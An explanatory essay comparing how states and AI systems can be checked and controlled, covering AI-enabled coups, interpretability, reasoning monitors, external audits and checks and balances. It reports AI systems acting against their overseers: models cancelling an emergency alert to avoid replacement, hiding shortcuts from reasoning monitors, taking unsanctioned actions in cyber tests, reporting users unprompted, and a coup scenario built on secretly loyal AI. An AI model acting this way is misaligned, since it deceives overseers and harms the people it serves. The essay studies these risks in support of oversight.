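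For states, the argument depends on three ways that governments rely on people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Its soldiers and police come from the population, so it can't mistreat people too badly without risking a mutiny or a coup. And human officials apply the law, so they can bend a rule that would produce a cruel result. AI could weaken all three by generating revenue, guarding the ruler and deciding legal cases.

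In *The perennial alignment problem*, Freestone describes rulers who gave rights to people they needed. Ordinary Athenians rowed the warships that defended the city, and gained political influence as a result. In 1918, after more than three years of total war, Britain gave the vote to almost all men and to many women over thirty. Surveillance used to need people too. Freestone notes that East Germany's secret police used one in every 63 citizens as informants, which eventually cost too much.

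But being needed doesn't always give people rights. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved, and Russian landlords depended on their serfs. Workers gain leverage when they can withhold their work, and rulers who need that work badly sometimes force them to do it. A state that no longer needed labour would have one less reason to listen to people, but also one less reason to oppress them.

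Governments are also far from automated. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified didn't exist, but the department was slow and inconsistent in acting on the findings because it had no clear process for doing so.

The strongest criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from sociology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the paper makes the danger worse. People in the scenario move towards disaster without serious opposition, although past technologies have provoked strikes, new laws and political movements. Jedlička expects AI to provoke large conflicts too, perhaps before it is very capable, because people act on what they expect a technology to do to them.

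Opposition seems likely, and it makes a smooth loss of human influence less plausible. But it doesn't refute the argument, because strikes and revolts work through a dependence on people that AI would reduce. A dockworkers' strike can stop a country's trade today but would achieve nothing in a fully automated port. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will have the most leverage before machines can replace them, when the danger is still easy to dismiss.

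### Oil money as a precedent

Some states already depend on their citizens much less than others. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil sales, and they call the harm that such wealth can do to democracy the political *resource curse*. *Resources and Responsiveness* summarises the usual explanation, which is that such a government doesn't need to raise taxes, so it doesn't need its citizens' consent to them. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and the rich.

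The evidence is suggestive. Freestone cites the political scientist Michael Ross's finding that oil-producing states are 50% more likely to be autocracies. Stanford CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* reports preliminary statistics linking state control of key industries to authoritarian rule and weak opposition. But countries with oil differ from others in many ways, and some were autocracies before they found oil. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them less democratic. Ross and a colleague replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies.

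There is wider agreement that a country's institutions matter. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Kuwait is an intermediate case. Its government depends on oil revenue, but Carnegie Endowment (2008) described its unruly elections as a possible model for other rentier states. Kuwait now looks less promising as a model, because in 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

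AI could make rulers less dependent on their people than oil does. An oil-rich king can do without his subjects' taxes but still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might eventually do those jobs too. But much of the money from AI is going to companies in long-established democracies, so Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is a closer and more hopeful comparison than the Gulf.

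Many oil states own their oil, but private companies own most advanced AI. If governments listen to the people who pay for them, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would listen to those companies. Bullock and colleagues therefore warn of two opposite dangers: a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to control everyone, and an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups with their own AI.

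### A coup without soldiers

Someone might also use AI to seize a state quickly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, starts from La Boétie's point that even dictators rely on other people. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The report describes how AI could remove this obstacle:

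1. An army replaces some of its soldiers with autonomous robots and drones. It needn't replace them all, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.
2. One person gains control of these machines. A head of state might insist that they obey the commander-in-chief, a developer might build in a hidden loyalty, or a hacker might take them over.
3. That person orders them to seize power, and there are no soldiers to refuse.
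4. The public strikes, but AI does the strikers' work.
5. The new ruler replaces human allies with AI as well, and then needs almost nobody.

Hidden loyalties could spread through AI systems with few people knowing. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project gradually replaces its human researchers with AI that obeys only him. He tells it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes this loyalty on to the next. Soon the army is using those systems, and robots loyal to him surround the White House.

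This depends on machines far more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges, and on robots that can replace soldiers in the street. The report also says it would currently be very difficult to give a major AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. The second step is easier to imagine in a crisis. A government that feared losing a war might buy autonomous weapons quickly, without making clear whether they should follow the law or the president when the two conflict.

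Forethought's researchers think a few people could gain power over everyone else without a coup. One of them, Rose Hadshar, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run Amazon now needs huge numbers of willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. If AI removes that limit, elections might continue while the few people who control AI choose the candidates and make the important decisions. Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from this and so has a reason to stop it, but people might not notice in time, or might accept generous payments from the state in place of influence.

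A ruler who replaced people with AI would also lose the people who could keep the AI under control. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter argued that such a coup would make it easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power, because the plotters would have to trust them completely. The ruler would depend on a single kind of machine rather than on six courtiers and the thousands below them, as La Boétie's tyrant did. The machine's loyalty might be much harder to judge than a courtier's.

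Part of Forethought's remedy is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Autonomous weapons that did this would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But generals may not want weapons that can disobey them, and a machine that can refuse a bad order can also misjudge the situation and refuse a good one. Anyone who wants AI to restrain its owners therefore has to trust its judgement when they disagree with it.

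### Whether AI could inherit a human outlook

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including diaries, sermons, court judgments and novels about soldiers who wouldn't shoot. They might have absorbed some of the outlook that makes people refuse orders. If so, AI systems would differ less from states than a comparison of what each is made of suggests.

Some evidence supports this. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a drug company and found evidence that the company was falsifying its trial results. Nobody had asked it to report this, but its instructions encouraged it to act boldly, and it emailed the authorities. Amodei describes a version of Claude that learned to cheat during training after developers had told it not to, and then began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad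 person. When the developers told it instead that cheating was allowed in those exercises, the wider misbehaviour stopped. People also go wrong because of guilt and self-image, so failures of this kind are at least familiar.

Other experiments suggest that the outlook is weak. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to carry out instructions in games where lying paid. When told to cheat as much as possible, the models usually complied fully, but most people did not. The models were more honest when explicitly forbidden to cheat in that particular task, so they could refuse, but they depended on someone giving them that instruction.

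In another of Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a fictional executive who planned to replace an AI system was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Most of the models tested cancelled the alert that would have brought help, at least some of the time. A human deciding whether to cancel it would have known from experience what it is to need air. Anthropic made the scenario deliberately extreme, and a model may behave differently in a real emergency than in one that looks like a test.

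In early 2026, the political scientist Kenneth Payne had three leading models play the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models had certainly read about Hiroshima, and could reason well about what their opponents would do. People take risks in games that they wouldn't take in life, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would act with real missiles. But it does show that a model can know about people's horror of nuclear war without sharing it.

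The human writing that AI models learn from also contains both good and bad. It includes the orders that sent Battalion 101 to Józefów and the excuses its men gave afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. A small amount of training had brought out a villainous character that the model had presumably learned from human stories.

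Some developers are trying to train refusal into their models directly. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to help them. It asks Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. La Boétie gave the same advice to the subjects of tyrants. However, the constitution applies to Anthropic's general models, and the company says it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

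Even a model with a good conscience would differ from a group of people, because all its copies would share that conscience. Suppose a plot needs a hundred people, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 13%. If a hundred copies of one model do the work instead, and all react the same way, that chance rises to 98%. Real copies would vary somewhat, since a model can respond differently to the same request, and using models from several companies would add variety. But someone who controls a model's training can change every copy at once, whereas a ruler who wants a hundred obedient officers has to persuade, bribe or replace them one at a time.

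## Reading an AI's code and reading an institution

If someone secretly gave every copy of a model a new loyalty, the change would be somewhere in the model's files. Nobody can open up a hundred officers and look for theirs. This suggests an argument that AI should be easier to check than a government:

1. What an AI system does depends on files that its developer holds.
2. Someone who reads those files can work out what the system will do.
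3. Nobody can read a government in this way.
4. So an AI system is easier to check than a government.

The first premise is close to true, although a system's behaviour also depends on the instructions and information people give it. The second is much weaker, and how weak it is depends on what the inspector reads.

### Program, weights, written reasoning and behaviour

The *program* is the ordinary code that runs a model. Its core can fit in a few hundred lines. A skilled programmer could read them in an afternoon and still not know what the model will do, because the same program can run a helpful model or a malicious one, depending on the weights it loads.

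The weights contain what the model has learned, but they are just numbers. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion of them, and reading one per second would take a thousand years. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* said in 2023 that researchers know exactly what arithmetic a model does, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

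Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is the easiest part to read because it is in plain language, but it may leave out what caused the decision. An inspector can also watch the system's behaviour without looking inside it. States have a rough counterpart to each of these.

| What an inspector examines | Counterpart in a state | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
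|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Constitution and rules of procedure | How the system handles information and which tools it can use | What it will use them for |
| Weights | The officials, with their habits and beliefs | In principle, everything the model has learned | For now, how most of it combines into a decision |
| Written reasoning | Memos and minutes | Plans and doubts that the model puts into words | Anything it doesn't write down |
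| Behaviour | Laws, budgets and wars | What the system does in the situations observed | What it would do in others |

### What the neurons do

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of it concerns neurons, units that respond to patterns in the input and contribute to the model's calculation. For years most researchers thought single neurons were a poor thing to study. In a network that recognises pictures, for example, they had found a neuron that reacted to cars seen from the front but also to the faces of cats. The usual explanation was that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they don't have enough neurons to represent each one separately. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead.

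This view changed quickly in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, showed that explanations using neurons need no more parts than explanations using the untangled features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to find some of the original evidence for tangled networks and now thinks that the field misread it. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model, even by its most generous measure.

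Cammarata thinks that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because their jobs have grown outwards, like branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He calls his essay a working hypothesis and the 90% figure the result of a preliminary audit. The figure also depends on what counts as one job and on whether to include a neuron's weakest responses.

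Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, that a model needs only a few of its neurons at any moment. When they kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model and switched off the rest, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, and found that the result depends on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model's calculation therefore has more parts to follow, even if each part is clear.

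The 90% estimate is also about individual neurons, and knowing what each neuron does is far from knowing what the model as a whole is doing. An auditor who had the job description of every clerk in a defence ministry would know who orders boots and who plans train timetables, but might still not know whether the ministry was preparing an invasion.

Anthropic has tested whether neurons can still help with inspection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons in open models rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, which agrees with Cammarata. They then took models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as acting differently after a secret cue, and compared every neuron with the same neuron before that training. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This kind of check might expose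 a secret loyalty, but it needs an earlier version of the model that everyone trusts, and the test used only behaviours that researchers had planted.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. The models did worse on questions about it, so a test of behaviour would suggest that the training had worked. But examining the neurons indicated that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Reading the weights thus contradicted the results of questioning the models, much as searching a warehouse can contradict an official's denial.

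### When the grader reads the reasoning

A model's written reasoning is useful to inspectors because it often reveals what the model plans to do. A model that plans to cheat on a programming task may write that it will, and a second model can read this and flag it. But this works only while the model has no reason to hide its plans.

Google found out by accident how fragile that is. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not produce Argon or any other released model. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common.

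Suppose those signs track the true number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 in some period at the start. It would have mentioned about 89 of them and left out about 11. In a period of the same length at the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving out about 46. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall of about a tenth, although the total had risen by a quarter and the number left unmentioned had quadrupled.

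In a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from a single small run. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a document Anthropic published in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it, like Google, had exposed written reasoning to pressure from grading.

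A record stays honest partly because nobody punishes people, or models, for what is in it. Tony Blair, whose government passed Britain's Freedom of Information Act in 2000, later regretted the Act, partly because he thought ministers and officials would stop writing frankly once they expected strangers to read their papers. Unlike people inspecting an AI, people inspecting a state can also question the person who wrote a memo and that person's colleagues.

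Models may also come to write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposted a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique for doing some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Inspectors can also be slow to learn how far to trust the reasoning they read. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

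### Copying, rerunning and restoring

A developer can copy a model, run it again from the same starting point, test it in thousands of invented situations, and restore an earlier version. Nobody can do any of this to a state. Historians still argue about whether Europe would have gone to war in 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver hadn't taken a wrong turn, and they will never settle it because they can't run that summer again.

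The UK's AI Security Institute could do something like this with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that invented false identities during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs of the evaluation. A single run would have had a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong. From 43 runs, one can estimate that the model misbehaves in this kind of test about a fifth of the time, with the true rate probably between 11% and 35%.

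Researchers can also change one detail and run the test again. Anthropic does this in its work on models that sabotage research they object to, comparing the runs to judge whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead. It treats the model's own written explanation with caution. A criminal court has to decide the same question about a defendant from a single event and witness testimony.

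A model's past behaviour can leave an enormous record that software can search. After Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No archive of a government's actions is nearly as complete. But people had to rely on one version of Claude to judge what other versions had done, which is a little like a ministry auditing itself.

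Even a large number of tests can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. If people give it ten million similar tasks a day, up to 3,000 failures a day would still be consistent with the perfect test record. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

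Restoring an earlier version is the most unusual of the four powers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users, then restored the previous version within days. When Napoleon's opponents restored the Bourbon kings in 1814, they could not restore the France of 1788, because people remembered the Revolution. A restored model has no memory of the period in between, but if the fault that led to the bad version was already present in the earlier one, restoring it does not remove the fault.

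### How people read a state

States are also hard to read, but people have had centuries to work out how. Archives show what officials wrote to each other, but they usually open long after the events. In 1939 the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany secretly agreed to divide Eastern Europe between them, and the Soviet government denied it until 1989. Audits are faster but depend on good records. The American defence department failed every audit from its first, in 2018, through 2024, mostly because it could not properly account for what it owned.

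Leaks depend on somebody inside the state. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on a secret history of the Vietnam War, gave newspapers most of its 7,000 pages. They showed that several American administrations had misled the public about the war. The government went to court to stop newspapers from printing them, and lost. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations, and he resigned about two weeks later.

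Because a state is made up of people, it is easier to understand as well as easier to restrain. A court can question officials under oath, and they may have reasons to tell the truth. An AI model can't decide to hand its own weights to a newspaper, and nobody can threaten it with prison for lying. Employees of the company that built it can still speak out, but they may not understand what the model is doing any better than an outside researcher does.

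A free press also helps a government learn what is happening in its own country. During the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, under Mao, local officials reported huge imaginary harvests. Even the country's top leaders could not get an accurate picture of the state they ran, and the government went on taking grain from starving villages. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a free press would have exposed the false figures, and that no famine of that kind has happened in a working democracy.

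These methods fail often, and they fail worst with foreign governments. In 2003 American and British intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. If the agencies had had the kind of access a developer has to its model, they could have searched every file. Someone who isn't the developer may be in the same position as those agencies.

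### Who may look

The companies that make the strongest models can inspect their weights, but the public can't. Cammarata and his critics could argue about neurons because they all had access to open models, but nobody outside the companies can check whether their findings hold for the best closed ones. The public can test how a released model behaves, but not one that a company uses only internally, and companies often show users just a summary of a model's written reasoning. Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and a company can't take back weights it has published.

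Outsiders therefore depend on evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its own risk report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

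Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that "low" was the right risk rating, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Limited capability is an uncomfortable reason for reassurance, because it will stop applying as the models improve.

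The terms of the review matter as much as its verdict. Jurkovic and his colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they read an account of the inspection and did not inspect the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, and redacted nothing. Just over two weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study for which it had much better access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to share its main conclusions and to say that the redactions existed. Readers therefore had to take more of the second study on trust, even though its evaluators had seen more.

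Amodei has promised that Anthropic will give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, and compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The social ties are a fair concern, though METR disclosed them itself and still published an unflattering review. The lack of authority is the more serious objection. Britain's chief public auditor can be dismissed only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it, while Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it wants. But states don't always protect their inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of the inspectors general who look for waste and fraud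 in American government departments.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even with better access, researchers would lack settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Accountants, by contrast, can audit a company using rules that their profession has agreed on. On this view it is too early to speak of auditing AI systems, and Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

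### Promises between states

Reading someone's present intentions would not be enough to make their promises reliable. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war is destructive and both sides could avoid the losses by agreeing at the start to what the war would probably decide. He gave two main answers. States may hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, so they misjudge each other. They may also face a *commitment problem*, in which both would gain from an agreement but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

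Suppose two countries, North and South, share an income of 100 a year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, but the damage permanently cuts the income to 80. Each has an even chance of winning today, but from next year North will have an 80% chance.

- If South fights now, it can expect half of 80, or 40 a year. Over ten years that is 400.
- If South waits, a war next year would give it only a fifth of 80, or 16. North can therefore demand nearly everything and leave South with 16 a year. Even if North gives South the whole 100 this year, South gets 100 plus nine times 16, or 244.
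- If they split the income equally every year, each gets 500 over the ten years.

A war now would also give North an expected 400, so both prefer the equal split. North may sincerely promise that split, and South may know that North is sincere. But next year North will be stronger, perhaps under a new government, and able to take more, so South attacks now. Perfect transparency about what North wants today would not prevent the war. A country that falls behind in an AI race may reason the same way.

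### Programs that read each other

People can read a program's code to see what it will decide, which they can't do with a government. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what follows from this, using a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is your score, and the second is the other player's.

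| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by defecting. Both players therefore defect and get 1, although both could have had 3.

In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that chooses for them, and each program can read the text of both programs before choosing. Suppose you submit this one: *if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect*. If the other player submits the same text, both programs cooperate and you each get 3. If the other player submits anything else, your program defects, and the other player gets 1 if their program defects or 0 if it cooperates. So neither player can gain by switching to a different program. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a *program equilibrium*. It lets the players cooperate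 in a game they play only once, without a court, reputation or trust.

The programs only compare texts, so they don't have to predict each other. This makes the method simple but very brittle, because one extra space in an otherwise identical program would make both sides defect. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them, which allows the texts to differ. Mutual defection is also stable. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither gains by changing only their own.

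If North could hand next year's decision to such a program and couldn't take it back, South would have no reason to attack. States that sign a treaty also hold identical texts, but people have to carry out the treaty, and they can change their minds. Showing each other their weights may not be enough for two countries, or two AI systems, to make binding promises.

That doesn't work yet, and the easiest part of the problem is showing that a particular model is the one in use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype in which a developer publishes a commitment to one model and later attaches a mathematical proof to each response that this model produced it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes 70 to 95 times the resources of running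 the model alone. That figure may fall, but the proof shows only which model answered, not whether the model is honest or what else the developer is running elsewhere.

Identical weights also don't guarantee identical conduct, because a model's behavior depends on its instructions, memory and tools as well. Two countries could run the same weights and tell their copies to do opposite things. To get Tennenholtz's result, each side would have to verify the whole system, including everything people could later say to it.

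If the weights differ, each side would need to prove from the other model's weights how that model will behave in every situation that matters. Testing can't supply such a proof, because a model that recognises 100,000 different words and parts of words could receive 10<sup>500</sup> different messages just 100 of these long. Interpretability might one day make the proof possible, but a list of what most neurons do is not close to one. Somebody would also have to write down exactly what to prove. This is easy in Tennenholtz's game, where "cooperate" is one of two moves, but nobody knows how to state mathematically that a system will never help its owner cheat on a treaty.

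## Checks on rulers as a model for controlling AI

People who design constitutions assume that rulers will sometimes be selfish or mistaken, and try to make sure that someone else can stop them. This approach does not require proof of how a ruler will behave, which nobody can yet provide for a powerful AI system.

James Madison described the problem of controlling rulers in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay that urged New Yorkers to accept the proposed American constitution. He argued that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also be made to control itself. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote. He considered elections the main restraint on rulers, but he believed experience had shown that "auxiliary precautions" were also needed.

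Madison wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own, so he thought the members of one branch should have little say in choosing the members of another or setting their pay. Members also needed legal powers to resist the other branches and a personal reason to use them. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who defends the Senate's powers out of vanity protects the public about as well as one who does it from duty. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses. He worried that a president might be too timid to use the veto in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis.

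The political theorist Stephen Holmes argues that the power to correct mistakes should be separate from the power to make them, because officials hate to admit their own mistakes but enjoy pointing out other people's.

Checks and balances rely on human motives. *Tools, Oracles, Genies and Sovereigns* (2015) compares the American founders' plan to clockwork, in which people follow their natures and the mechanism prevents tyranny. An AI system has whatever motives its training produced. Madison couldn't choose senators' motives, but a developer could try to give one AI system a strong wish to expose another's errors. The attempt might fail without the developer noticing.

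Madison also rejected the idea of protecting minorities by creating an authority that doesn't depend on society, such as a hereditary king. He thought this a poor safeguard because such an authority might side with the majority or turn on everyone. He preferred a large society with so many different interests that a majority could rarely unite to oppress anyone. Some people now hope for a benevolent superintelligence that would rule above politics, which would be an authority of the type Madison rejected.

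AI companies have borrowed the word "constitution" but not many of the checks that constitutions place on rulers. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Claude's constitution isn't one, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) objects that one firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and changes the rules for users as it likes. The point about infrastructure fits Google better than Anthropic or OpenAI, which rent most of their computing power. The article argues that civil society should write the rules instead, and that people should be able to leave a system and take their data with them.

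### The state as a many-part intelligence

In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* (2024), Micha Elsner argues that AI researchers should learn from states:

1. The best candidate for a practical superintelligence is a system of many AI agents working together.
2. States also combine different intelligences to achieve things that no individual could.
3. So superintelligence would have a precedent, and we needn't predict its behaviour from first principles alone.
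4. States already show some of the problems that people expect from AI, including principal-agent problems and instrumental convergence.
5. Political philosophy therefore offers possible solutions, and can expose flaws in solutions that others have proposed.

A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whom the principal can't fully observe. In September 1931, Japanese army officers in Manchuria blew up a section of railway, blamed the Chinese and used the explosion as an excuse to conquer the region. The government in Tokyo had not ordered this and could not stop it. An AI system that delegates work to thousands of other agents could similarly lose control of them, even if the people in charge controlled that system well.

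The Bolsheviks are a good example of instrumental convergence. In 1917 Lenin wanted to replace the standing army with armed workers, and expected the state to wither away eventually. Three years later his government had conscription, a secret police force and an army of about five million, because it would probably have lost the civil war without them. The government also had a principal-agent problem, since tens of thousands of its officers had served the tsar, so it assigned political commissars to watch them and countersign their orders.

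Elsner draws on checks and balances and on Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy, which is related to her view that power comes from people acting together. Both describe how the preferences of a state's constituents limit what it does, and Elsner thinks this could also apply to artificial systems. For example, an AI that makes plans might depend on other AIs to write and test its programs. If those AIs would refuse an order they considered illegitimate, the planner would have to take their views into account. People would benefit only if the other AIs cared about people, or if people kept some of the essential jobs.

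Elsner's comparison is weaker for a system whose agents are all copies of one model, because the copies are more likely than a state's officials to make the same mistake.

Elsner also warns that computing could make the world less stable by reducing how many people take part in a state's decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, according to some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo but needed two other officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Automating such decisions would remove that chance to object. Elsner adds that competition gives states a reason to build dangerous systems, so the model proposed for restraining AI is also one of the sources of the risk.

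### Government as a program with guns

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had made a more hopeful comparison in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006). He argued that complex programs and governments are both sets of rules, which makes a government "a giant computer program—with guns". Some of these programs went badly wrong in the twentieth century, as when the Soviet Union turned on its own people and Nazi Germany attacked its neighbours.

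Hall thought Americans had a better system than Germans or Russians because no individual or small group controlled it, while millions of people could influence it when it helped or hurt them, for example by voting. He didn't think Americans were more moral; such a system can behave better than the people in it. He concluded that an individual AI needn't answer directly to the public, as long as it is supervised by systems that do.

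Korea's history supports Hall's view that the system matters more than the character of the people. North and South shared a language and history until 1945, and now have very different governments. But the signals have to come from everyone, because divided power can still be used mercilessly against people who have no share in it. The American census of 1790 counted almost 700,000 enslaved people, nearly a fifth of the population. For more than seventy years, Congress, presidents and courts restrained each other while enslaved people could not vote and got almost no protection from any of them.

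Hall also suggested keeping AI under constant observation. He wrote that children begin by lying and stealing as much as they can, and stop partly because they get caught. In a village where everyone is watching, it is easier to be good than to pretend to be. Observation works less well if the AI can tell when nobody is watching.

### What hidden effort costs

Economists have a simple way to calculate the cost of delegating to someone you can't observe. Suppose a project earns its owner 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It has an 80% chance of success if the manager works hard and 50% otherwise. For the manager, the effort of working hard is as bad as losing 12. The manager has no better job to go to, and the owner can't impose a fine for failure.

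- If the owner can see how hard the manager works, a payment of 12 for hard work is enough. The owner keeps 160 minus 12, or 148, on average.
- If the owner can see only the result, the manager needs a bonus for success. Hard work raises the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points, so a bonus of 40 is the smallest that makes the effort worth 12. The manager can expect 80% of 40, or 32, and the owner keeps 128.

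The manager now gets 20 more than the work costs. This extra is an *agency rent*, the gain an agent makes because the principal can't observe or control everything. The owner pays it willingly, since a manager with no bonus would bring in only 100 on average.

Competition doesn't always remove the rent. If another manager offered to do the job for a bonus of 20, the owner should refuse, because that manager would have no reason to work hard. Better information is more useful. If a lazy manager had only a 20% chance of success, the owner could learn much more about effort from the result. A bonus of 20 would then be enough, and the rent would fall to 4.

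An AI system might not receive wages, but it could gain computing power, money or influence to use for its own purposes. These rents would probably grow as the system's work became harder to judge, and shrink if overseers could read its reasoning or run the system again.

### Ordinary rents and extraordinary harm

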